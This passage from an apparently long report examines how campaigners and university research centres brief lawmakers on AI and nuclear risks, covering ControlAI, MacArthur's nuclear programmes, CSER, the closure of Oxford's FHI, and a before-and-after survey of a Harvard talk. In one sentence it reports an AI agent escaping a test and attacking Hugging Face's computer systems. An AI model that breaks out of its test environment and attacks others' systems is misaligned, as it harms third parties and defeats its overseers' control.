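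Some of the signatories have also raised the issue in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and other members proposed amending a cyber security bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted the amendment with the group's help, and eleven MPs from three parties backed it. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. Helping a sympathetic MP draft a clause is a much more direct way to influence legislation than collecting a signature, though backbench amendments rarely become law without the government's agreement.

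In Canada, one ControlAI staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* attributes the hearings to the group's work, which is plausible. But a hearing commits a government to very little, as scientists found after testifying on nuclear winter in 1984.

By the end of July 2026 British politics had shifted somewhat in ControlAI's direction. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reports that a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister to attend cabinet and that Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, was leading the parliamentary campaign. Ahmed puts the number of supporters at more than 125, which is close to the figure in May, so either recruitment had slowed or the campaign was still using an old total.

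The same month, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lawmakers who began to worry about AI that summer may have done so because of the news, whether or not they had been briefed. Their reasons for supporting the campaign also vary. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean large investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, along with guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat. Berger supports ControlAI's campaign, but an MP who wants more British AI might well vote differently on a bill from one who wants to prohibit superintelligence.

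### Academic briefings and courses for staff

University researchers usually brief lawmakers without asking them to sign anything. They may want to protect their reputation for neutrality, and in the United States they must also follow lobbying rules. Unlike García Martínez, a professor who studies AI can explain the danger without relying on the authority of Nobel laureates. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that legislators trust university research more than research from advocacy groups and think tanks.

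Academics can lose this advantage if they behave like campaigners. Members of the Physicists Coalition act as both academics and campaigners when they visit Congress. That is respectable as long as they are open about it, but congressional staff may then reasonably treat what they hear as advocacy and give it less weight.

Courses for legislative staff give researchers much more time. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, for example, began inviting congressional staff to a three-day boot camp in 2022. Staff can learn how AI systems work, question several experts who disagree, and get to know people they can phone later. These contacts may be the most valuable benefit, because an aide often needs an answer within hours when a bill or hearing is imminent. An aide who has taken a course can also explain the subject to colleagues and to the lawmaker, much as the Brazilian mayors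 seem to have done with their tax officials.

Staff change jobs often, however, and take what they learned with them. Those who apply for a course on AI are probably interested in it already, so their satisfaction with the course is weak evidence that it made a difference. An organiser with more applicants than places could choose participants by lottery, then later compare how the offices of those who did and didn't get places had dealt with AI, for instance in hearings or draft bills. This would cost almost nothing and produce much better evidence than an end-of-course questionnaire.

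A course on catastrophic risk would also have to compete for attention with subjects that affect staff more immediately. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration deals with this by starting from what an office has asked for. An office working on data centres or military procurement might want help with those, and a researcher could raise the larger dangers where relevant. But offices rarely ask about risks they haven't heard of. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive people, something they would not have asked about in a survey of their needs.

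### Giving information or asking for a commitment

Zelizer's trial is the best evidence that lawmakers will change their public positions without pressure. But most of the bills in the trial offered popular benefits to veterans, and a legislator who liked a bill had an obvious way to act on it. A lecture on the probability of nuclear war offers no obvious action. Lawmakers who leave a briefing alarmed but with nothing to do will probably turn to other business within days.

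A request solves that problem and reliably shows the organiser how interested lawmakers are. Public support can also attract more support, which seems to have happened in Britain. However, lawmakers will recognise a visitor who makes a request as an advocate. Camp and colleagues' advocate had good relationships and accurate information, but had no detectable success in persuading legislators. ControlAI's much higher success rate doesn't contradict this, because its statement started with no supporters, while the veterans' advocate had to raise cosponsorship above what the bills would have attracted anyway.

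Requests also give briefers a reason to leave out doubts, for example when they need a signature by the end of the meeting. Zelizer's flawed bill shows that full information can reduce support. García Martínez insists on honesty and advises briefers to admit what they don't know, but this will be harder for organisations that judge their staff by conversion rates.

For most university researchers, it is better to inform first and then describe several things a lawmaker could do, such as putting a question to a minister, asking for a hearing or requesting a technical review. This answers the parliamentarian who wanted to know what to do, while leaving the choice to the lawmaker. An organiser can also count these actions, some of which take more effort than a signature. A campaign group has less neutrality to lose, so it can reasonably ask for more, preferably a specific vote or amendment once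 a lawmaker understands the issue.

ControlAI could resolve some of the uncertainty about its method with little extra work. It intends to approach every relevant lawmaker eventually, so it could choose at random whom to approach first and compare the two groups' speeches, questions and votes before contacting the rest. Because supporters recruit their colleagues, some of the effect would spread to the comparison group and make the briefings look less effective than they were. The results would still be better evidence of whether briefings change what lawmakers do than another hundred signatures would be.

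## Setting up and running a research centre

An aide who liked a briefing in March may need help with a bill in October, when the expert who gave the briefing is abroad or busy with other work. A research centre gives the aide somewhere to call. Its staff can keep studying a subject through years when no official asks about it, host visitors who take the research back to their own institutions, and train students who later work in government.

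Georgia Tech, an engineering university in Atlanta, ran a fairly typical centre. In the 15 months to March 2007, 23 scientists and engineers took its seminar on international security, according to the Sam Nunn Security Program (2007). In one exercise they played the National Security Council and briefed a North Korean diplomat on their conclusions about his country's weapons. They also spent a week in Washington, where they met scientists who had moved into policy jobs at the State Department, the CIA and a senator's office. The centre's staff advised or briefed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and governments from Liberia to Mongolia. The centre compiled this list of activities for the foundation that funded it, and the list provides little evidence of what the activities changed.

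### MacArthur's plan for 100 new experts

The MacArthur Foundation launched its Science, Technology and Security Initiative in 2003 and planned to spend about $50 million on it over five to seven years. The foundation wanted a new generation of university scientists to work on security policy and to have better links with officials. The scientists who had entered policy through the Manhattan Project and the Cold War were retiring. Two other foundations, W. Alton Jones and Merck, had stopped funding international security in the autumn of 2001.

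Few young people were replacing those who left. In Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003), Judith Reppy said her peace studies programme at Cornell had no doctoral candidate working on nuclear weapons. Frank von Hippel of Princeton knew of no new US faculty appointment in the field since the end of the Cold War.

MacArthur's first grants gave nine universities about $10.4 million in total, mostly over three years. Five of them, including Georgia Tech, used the money to create tenured posts and agreed to keep paying for them if MacArthur stopped. This was sensible, because a tenured professor can stay at a university through several changes of funder.

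MacArthur reviewed the initiative in March 2007. It had set out to add 100 new professionals to the field, and the reviewers expected it to reach 60% to 70% of that number by the end of the grants. Taking the middle of the range,

$50 million ÷ 65 ≈ $770,000 per new expert

This overstates the cost, since the money also paid for an office in Washington, advocacy groups and experts in other countries. But some of the 65 would probably have entered the field without MacArthur's help. Most of them worked on nuclear and space weapons, subjects the foundation had supported for years, and the initiative had not created a sizeable community in newer subjects such as biosecurity.

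The reviewers admired the initiative and MacArthur published their findings, so their criticisms are more informative than their praise.

### Science department or policy school

The initiative fell short partly because universities created fewer faculty posts than expected. Science departments award tenure for work in their own discipline, and von Hippel told Physics Today that physics departments "do not see nuclear weapons policy analysis as physics". A young physicist who spends three years on warhead policy will have fewer physics papers than a rival who spends that time on physics.

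By 2007 the reviewers doubted that science and engineering departments were promising places for junior scholars in the field, and thought even tenured scholars might be uncomfortable there. They thought schools of public policy offered better prospects, although the universities concerned had not promised many new posts. The move probably has a drawback, because a physicist in a policy school has less daily contact with other physicists, and the Physicists Coalition later found it worthwhile to recruit physicists in their own departments.

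By then, MacArthur had directly supported about three dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Many of the students doubted they would ever find a permanent academic job, and others had already left for think tanks and advocacy groups. This disappointed the foundation, which wanted researchers based in universities. It may have been less of a loss to policy, because the reviewers observed that a technical doctorate impresses people in Washington long after its holder has stopped being competitive in research.

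### Why most centres had little effect

Most of the centres hired experts but had little influence on policy. The reviewers wrote that grantees most often had "negligible impact", which they blamed on the grantees' lack of skill and commitment in publicising their work. The few centres with good press contacts appeared hundreds of times in searches of news databases.

The finding is more convincing than its explanation. News coverage measures publicity, and a centre can get plenty of it without changing an official's mind. The audience's receptiveness probably mattered more, as it did in the Canadian survey by Landry and colleagues, and the reviewers described the period as a time of low regard for science in American politics.

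The reviewers also complained that expertise was spread thinly. Georgia Tech's programme, for example, had researchers studying drones, port security, the technology of Liberia's truth commission and the use of sports stadiums as field hospitals. Each subject may have deserved attention, but an official with a question about plutonium needs somebody who has worked on plutonium for years. The reviewers advised MacArthur to choose a few policy areas and support them for longer.

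### The office in Washington

MacArthur expected most professors to need help reaching officials, so it paid the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, to open a Center for Science, Technology and Security Policy in Washington. The center was supposed to bring university research to policymakers and tell researchers what policymakers needed to know. Fanton, then MacArthur's president, told grantees that the AAAS provided "the backbone for this initiative".

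The office's staff had excellent contacts and arranged meetings and talks on Capitol Hill, but they did much less to tell the universities what officials wanted. The best-known researchers respected the office but didn't need it, because they had their own contacts. Newer centres needed more help than they got, and some grantees didn't know about the office's services or weren't inclined to use them.

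The office was most useful when it convened experts itself. Its task force on the reliable replacement warhead, a proposed new American nuclear weapon, included several people from the university centres. Members of Congress and a House appropriations subcommittee cited the task force's report in their decisions about the programme. The AAAS's neutrality gave the report some of its authority.

The reviewers concluded, however, that influence ultimately depends on "retail" relationships, in which a particular expert and a particular decision-maker come to trust each other through direct contact. An intermediary office can introduce the two, but it can't maintain the relationship for them or produce a suitable expert whenever a bill comes up.

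Another MacArthur grant helped to start the Jefferson Science Fellowships, which placed university scientists in full-time policy jobs at the State Department for a year, after which they could stay on as part-time consultants for five more. Sixteen scientists served in the first three years. Working alongside officials for a year is probably a better way to earn their trust than a series of receptions, though few professors can spare the time.

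### The nuclear fuel partnership

The reviewers' one clear success involved experts who took sides. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a plan for countries to reprocess and reuse spent reactor fuel within an internationally managed system. The administration said this would reduce waste and make it harder to divert material to weapons. Many Democrats and moderate Republicans liked the aims but thought the plan was hasty and likely to encourage proliferation. Reprocessing separates out plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

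Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security developed a detailed technical critique with experts at the Council on Foreign Relations and George Mason University. They then joined a coalition of advocacy groups that included the Federation of American Scientists and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which both also had MacArthur grants. Congress cut the proposed budget for fiscal year 2007 by about a third.

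Congressional staff and advocates agreed that this would not have happened without the experts' analysis and personal involvement. But they had taken part in the effort, and the review was the funder's own, so they had reasons to be generous. Members of both parties were already uneasy about the plan and might have trimmed its budget anyway. Still, this is better evidence of influence than the Physicists Coalition's letters on New START, because Congress controlled the money and its own staff credited the scientists.

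The AAAS office could hardly have joined such a campaign without damaging its reputation for neutrality, which the warhead task force depended on. A university centre also has to choose between campaigning and protecting a reputation for neutrality. Princeton's experts did the analysis and left most of the advocacy to advocacy groups, which seems a reasonable compromise. This arrangement also suits American law, which doesn't allow a foundation to earmark its grants for lobbying.

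### MacArthur's second programme and its exit

MacArthur later concentrated on a single, much larger goal through its Nuclear Challenges programme, which sought to end the production of weapons-usable highly enriched uranium and plutonium and eliminate the world's stockpiles. The foundation hoped for a stable system of treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants to 88 organisations, totalling $100.8 million.

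ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), an evaluation that MacArthur commissioned, drew on interviews, surveys and an analysis of what members of Congress had said and done. Grantees had produced credible proposals, got them to officials and contributed to some specific decisions, including the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and funding for research into submarine reactors that would run on uranium unsuitable for bombs. But the treaty system was considerably weaker than at the start, and the evaluators found no "clear line of sight" from the grants to the larger goals.

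The programme had also placed 18 fellows in Congress, nearly all in members' own offices. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate during the most recent Congress. But senators who want a nuclear specialist on their staff are probably more likely to introduce nuclear bills anyway, and ORS Impact acknowledged that it couldn't tell how far the fellows had influenced what their hosts did. Crowley and colleagues avoided this problem in their trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration by assigning congressional offices at random.

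Some officials told the evaluators that grantees lacked political awareness or misunderstood when Congress could act. This criticism fits the 2007 finding about trust, since an expert who talks to the same aide every month would know when the committee votes.

The programme's goal was arguably out of reach for any group of universities and think tanks. During those years President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran and from a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The evaluators accepted that outside experts could do little beyond giving advice and keeping dialogue open. The MacArthur Foundation warned that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would be a misuse of the report. Its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* nevertheless gives the lack of a clear path to the goal as the reason for ending the foundation's nuclear grants.

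The MacArthur Foundation spent roughly $30 million more as it left the field. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on 62 interviews, about half of them with grantees. It reported "good progress" in supporting ten organisations that the field relied on. That seems generous, since fewer than half had found any replacement money. MacArthur had been the largest foundation left in the field, and most of the ten worried about whether they could carry on as before. A funder's exit can also undo its own recruiting. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor funding and working conditions.

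### How the Cambridge centre works

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has a broader remit than the MacArthur centres, covering AI, biological and environmental dangers as well as nuclear war. The philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began discussing the idea in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011. They founded the centre with the astronomer Martin Rees, who had taken part in the Pugwash conferences in the 1980s. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in 2015.

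According to Tallinn, the founders had three different centres in mind: one with strong links to the British government, one that would raise the subject's profile worldwide, and one that would do "hardcore" academic research. CSER (2021) describes an attempt to combine all three, and notes that influencing policy leaves less time for writing and teaching.

The researchers bear most of that burden. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, draws on interviews and a focus group with CSER staff. It warns that officials may ignore advice, that researchers often can't prove they made a difference, and that job applications have a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for policy work. MacArthur's young physicists had faced much the same problem nearly twenty years earlier.

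A research centre can use several channels at once, as CSER did in the autumn and winter of 2019–20. It held an internal seminar most weeks, and it usually held a private discussion with each person it invited to give a public lecture. Zia Mian, from the Princeton programme, did both on the same day in October. In January 2020 CSER's director, Catherine Rhodes, and the former defence secretary Des Browne spoke at a closed briefing for MPs on biological threats. CSER has also run more than thirty workshops for academics, officials and companies.

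Before a workshop connected with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, the centre's staff asked someone who knew the negotiations what was realistically achievable. They then asked each participant what they expected from the workshop. Each participant had five minutes to speak, and it was agreed that nobody would attribute remarks. Afterwards, staff wrote versions of the report for different readers and submitted the report to the convention.

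Visitors stay for between a few days and several months. CSER hosted four visiting researchers in the summer of 2019. One co-authored two papers with its staff and helped develop a role-playing exercise about AI. Another wrote a report on autonomous weapons and then got a position at a Harvard research centre. The other two helped build a historical database and wrote a report on uncertainties in the field. That is a lot of useful work for one summer, although CSER presumably chose capable people who would have done something useful elsewhere.

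Centres can also take advantage of chance meetings. In 2014 CSER wanted contacts among policymakers and scientists in the European Union. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which brings officials to the university to meet researchers, introduced CSER to Kenan Poleo, one of its policy fellows. Through that meeting CSER won the support of the Foreign Office's Science and Innovation Network. The network took part in CSER's Berlin workshop on extreme technological risks, then invited some participants and CSER academics to a government event on biotechnology. It also helped CSER work with the German government.

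Price told this story for CSaP, the centre that had made the introduction, so both sides had an interest in presenting it as a success. It describes contacts but doesn't mention any decision that they changed. But it shows why an organisation can do more with an introduction than a visiting lecturer can. CSER had staff to organise a workshop in another country and was still operating when the second invitation came.

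CSER has been fairly willing to campaign. Its guide for researchers includes instructions for setting up a parliamentary group and getting a bill before Parliament, and lists lobbying among the skills required. CSER claims this work has given it considerable influence, but the work also makes the centre look less like the AAAS and more like the advocacy groups that worked with Princeton.

### How Oxford's institute closed

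The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed on 16 April 2024, studied many of the same dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years' funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. It grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic, and its researchers spoke to the British Parliament and the United Nations. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience.

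From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, stopped it from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the institute since 2006, describes "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

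The faculty had grievances too. The journalist Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty reproved FHI staff for travelling without risk assessments, and had to pay the bill when they forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before becoming CSER's first executive director, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI had also asked its largest donor to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which displeased Oxford.

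These quarrels reflected a disagreement about what counted as good work. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests but was more conventionally academic, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. This suggests that the faculty could tolerate the subject and that FHI's way of working was much of the problem.

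In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. The affair left the institute without its director for months when it badly needed someone to negotiate, but it can't have caused the hiring freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. Bostrom says the university told him the affair played no part in the closure.

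Bostrom says the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. The faculty's chair declined to be interviewed and Oxford issued only a short statement, so most of the details come from people who lost their jobs or had already left. Several of them, though, blame FHI as well as the faculty. FHI's final report suggests that investing more in university politics and relationships might have helped, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

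In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford received the largest donation in its faculty's history, but much of it went unspent because the faculty lacked the staff to process new hires and then froze hiring. The team working on AI governance left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI's leaders also discussed leaving the university or moving to the physics department, but the staff valued the Oxford name, and FHI did neither.

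### Who pays, and what they get

FHI's income shows how quickly a centre can come to depend on one donor.

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | About £0.8 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
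| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, a foundation | 2017 and 2018 | £14.9 million |

Open Philanthropy's two grants totalled more than three times what Martin, Amlin and private donors had given FHI in its first decade. FHI later asked Open Philanthropy to intervene with the vice-chancellor.

The best research on what funders get for their money comes from nuclear policy, and concerns think tanks more than universities. In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) surveyed the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed people in the field. Effectively all 45 had taken money from companies that make nuclear weapons systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They concluded that this funding had real effects on intellectual freedom. In *Leading British think tanks among those compromised by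 nuclear weapons firms funding*, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament gives examples from the interviews. Analysts described censoring themselves, and some projects ended after a company linked to nuclear weapons gave money.

Think tanks often deny that donors influence them, and some have cited their own reports on arms control as evidence, according to World BEYOND War's *How the Nuclear Weapons Industry Is Dominating Think Tank Research*. Individual reports don't settle the matter. Egeland and Pelopidas write in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* that they worry mainly about the overall makeup of the field. Every analyst could be honest while the donors' money determined which analysts had jobs. The size of the effect is unknown, because almost every think tank took such funding and hardly any were left for comparison. MacArthur's departure has probably made the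 field more dependent on these donors.

Many donors to AI safety centres already believe that AI could be catastrophic, so sceptics may suspect that the centres exist to confirm that belief. When Lalitha Sundaram, a biologist, joined CSER, she worried that outsiders would dismiss it as "flakey doom-mongering" or a vanity project for its founders. Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science. Several of FHI's researchers were closely associated with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Émile Torres, a former supporter, has argued that longtermism has eugenic motives, citing Bostrom's email and apology as evidence.

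The centres have answered the charge of poor science mainly by publishing. FHI's researchers began to present regularly at AI conferences, partly to win over sceptical practitioners. In 2021 CSER reported publishing five papers in Nature group journals within a few months. This is a fair reply to doubts about rigour, but peer reviewers judge how well researchers answered a question, and donors can still influence which questions researchers ask.

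FHI's better argument about donors was that ordinary funding distorted its research more than donors did. In its early years it had to seek academic grants, and one member complained that this "forces us to do some work that is less relevant". It also spent several years on insurance models for Amlin. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money let the researchers choose their own subjects. This is an advantage, though a donor who shares a centre's beliefs has little need to attach conditions.

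CSER has published criticism of its own field. This is some evidence of independence, because a centre that existed only to please worried donors would have had little reason to do so. In 2019 three researchers, two of them from CSER, reviewed methods for estimating the probability of human extinction. They found that others in their field often relied on claims based on poor uses of those methods, even when better ones existed.

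A donor's conduct can also damage a centre. In the summer of 2022, some FHI staff were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums for work on the long-term future. His business collapsed that autumn amid a huge fraud, which hurt the reputations of the institute and his other allies.

### The main centres in 2025 and 2026

CSER has survived by becoming part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023. The institute also contains the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a centre for human-inspired AI. In February 2025 CSER still described itself as a full-time team of fourteen, about a third of FHI's size at its peak. Being among other interdisciplinary centres makes it less likely to outgrow its hosts or to have its engineers' work judged by philosophers.

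Funding is a recurring problem. CSER's grants from the Isaac Newton Trust and other donors covered 2019 to 2024, so it has had to find new money since. The Leverhulme Centre began in 2016 with £10 million for the ten years to 2026.

MacArthur no longer funds the nuclear centres, but some of those it supported are still active. The University of Illinois, which received $1.35 million in the first round of grants in 2003, was hosting talks on nuclear risk in April 2026. Princeton's programme helped start the Physicists Coalition long after MacArthur's initiative ended. Both worked on arms control before MacArthur funded them, which is probably one reason they could continue without its money.

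## Measuring what a single talk changed

Universities usually know how many people came to a talk, but they seldom know what those people believed beforehand. A talk about the dangers of AI at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 was an exception, because the audience answered the same questions before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A survey like this costs little and is far more informative than a headcount, but it can't show whether the change lasted, and it leaves out everyone who didn't complete both questionnaires.

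### The Harvard book talk

The event was a public evening lecture in a series run by Harvard's science division, its library and the Harvard Book Store. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

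The speaker and the moderator wrote the survey themselves. They published their wording, their counts and a frank list of limitations, which is more than most organisers do. But one of them was arguing for the conclusion of a book on sale, and nobody independent chose the questions or the analysis.

The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference, and chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence in that answer and said how far they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the second questionnaire only, they also reported how much they had already heard about the arguments.

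About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first questionnaire and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two. Twenty-nine of the 89 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
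| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The pattern makes sense if the talk was informative, because newcomers had the most to learn. Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections. They are right to be cautious, since this depends on two people out of ten.

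A bigger problem is that people rated their prior familiarity after the talk. Those who have just heard a surprising argument may decide that they had known only "a little" before, while those who heard nothing new may rate themselves more highly. This could produce much of the pattern in the table even if real familiarity made no difference. Asking the question before the talk would have easily avoided the problem.

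Kestin and Soares also report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds much larger than the change in the average. Both figures are midpoints of ranges, so somebody whose private estimate went from 59% to 61% would have moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range and counted as a 20-point rise. The average depends on the same midpoints, but a few people crossing a boundary can't shift it as much.

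The audience was already very worried before the talk. Its average estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023, and the researchers' median was only 5%. Among the matched respondents, 93% already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls that used the same sentence. The figure had little room to rise, and after the talk it was 96%.

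Only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers, although Harvard advertised the lecture mainly to its faculty of arts and sciences and to the bookshop's mailing list. Four were undergraduates, about half worked outside universities, and another 13 were retired. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a computer science department would react to the same talk.

### The attendees who are missing from the average

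The published average leaves out about 91 of the 180 people in the room. Forty answered only the first questionnaire, 24 answered only the second, and the remaining 27 or so apparently answered neither. Some of the 40 may have left early because they were bored or unconvinced, in which case the average leaves out the people the talk affected least.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that none of the 91 changed their estimate at all. The average change across the whole audience would then be

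(89 × 6.4 + 91 × 0) ÷ 180 ≈ 3.2 percentage points

or half the published figure. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows what the 91 thought. For the true average change to be zero, they would have had to lower their estimates by about 6.3 points each, which seems unlikely after an hour that consisted mostly of arguments for concern. The talk probably did raise the average answer that evening, though perhaps by nearer three points than six.

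Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves really were as common as they observed than if people were equally likely to move up or down. That practically rules out random wavering among the 89. But an organiser can't use a statistical test to learn about the missing people, or why the others changed their answers.

### Persuasion, politeness and fading

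Some of the 29 who moved up were presumably persuaded. Others may have felt that a higher number was expected, after an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped for one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this possibility and point out that the polling was anonymous, which reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it.

They also found that respondents' confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and that people who raised their risk estimates tended to become more confident too. They take this as a sign that beliefs really changed. It's weak evidence, because someone influenced by the mood of the evening would also leave more confident.

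Answers also vary when nothing has happened to change them, so it matters that Kestin and Soares counted both rises and falls. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each, using media items about AI risk. It counted an item as effective for anyone whose estimate rose, and treated a fall as no change. By this measure, the items raised awareness in between 26% and 64% of participants.

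In an informal poll of about 500 Americans, 20% of respondents raised their estimate of the risk from AI after reading a single argument about it, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by only about 1.3 points. Counting only the increases could exaggerate the arguments' effect by suggesting that they had persuaded a fifth of their readers. The pollsters also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and it did better at raising estimates than two of the ten real ones.

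A real change of mind can still fade within weeks. Nobody contacted the Harvard audience again, so we can't know whether the newcomers' 12-point shift lasted until April. Training courses give some idea of what to expect. In *Evaluating the impact of an intensive education workshop on evidence-informed decision making*, participants' average score for knowledge and skills rose from 9.5 to 15.1 by the end of the workshop but had fallen to 13.2 six months later, a loss of about a third of the gain. An intensive workshop gives people practice in what they learn, so opinions formed during an hour's lecture may well fade faster.

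The difference between these three explanations matters to an organiser, because lasting persuasion might eventually affect what people do, while politeness is of no use. A change that fades may still be useful if the speaker can offer people something to do that evening, as the Physicists Coalition does with its sign-up meetings.

### A changed mind is not necessarily a better-informed one

Even a lasting change of belief would not be evidence that the new belief is correct. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), different persuaders argued by text message for the same ten British policy positions. Ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI systems by about 12.9. Since the positions were the same, these differences came from the persuaders' skill, especially how much information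 they could supply in a short conversation, and not from whether the positions were right.

Better information can also make people less worried. In the informal American poll, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, probably because it gave the experts' figure as around 5%, well below many respondents' initial estimates. If Kestin had dwelt on the researchers' median of 5%, the Harvard audience might have lowered its estimates, and an organiser who wanted concern to rise would have called the evening a failure. The researchers may be wrong, and they answered a slightly different question two years earlier. But an audience that learns about expert disagreement is better informed whichever way its estimates move.

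Organisers can test attendees' factual knowledge and short-term forecasts, although nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against the outcome. A speaker on nuclear war could ask how many warheads exist or how a past false alarm came about. A speaker on AI could ask the audience to forecast something that will be settled within a year, such as whether a model will pass a particular test, and later check whether attendees forecast better than people who did not attend. Such questions would at least show whether a talk taught people something or only alarmed them.

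### How to design a better test

An organiser should decide what would count as success and write it down before the event. Otherwise it's too easy to measure many things and report the one that changed. The organisers of a 2023 conference in Melbourne for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, compared 38 attendees with 40 non-attendees. They tracked twenty attitudes and behaviours over six months. The only significant difference was in donations, which fell sharply among the non-attendees.

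With twenty outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone produces one statistically significant result on average. The Melbourne organisers didn't believe theirs, which could be read as evidence that conferences keep people giving. They suspected that it came mainly from people who give once a year, around the end of the Australian financial year in June, and so appeared to have stopped giving by the time of the second survey.

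The next step is to find a comparison group, since the news can change opinions about AI or nuclear weapons within a month. The Melbourne survey had one, but its members differed from the attendees from the start, averaging 4.9 friends in the movement compared with the attendees' 12.9. The best way to avoid such differences is to invite people at random, as Hjort and colleagues did with Brazilian mayors.

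Because it is hard to turn away half a department, organisers who want a comparison group can stagger their visits to different departments. Suppose twenty physics departments want a talk on nuclear risk. The organiser randomly picks ten to visit in October, visits the other ten in March, and surveys all twenty in September and February. By February only the first ten have heard the talk, while all twenty have followed the same news. The difference between the two groups' changes in survey answers is an estimate of the talk's effect.

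A comparison group can also do something unrelated instead of hearing the talk. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants chat with an AI about a neutral topic, then subtracted the change in this group's answers from the change in everyone else's. This removes changes that happen only because people answer the same question twice.

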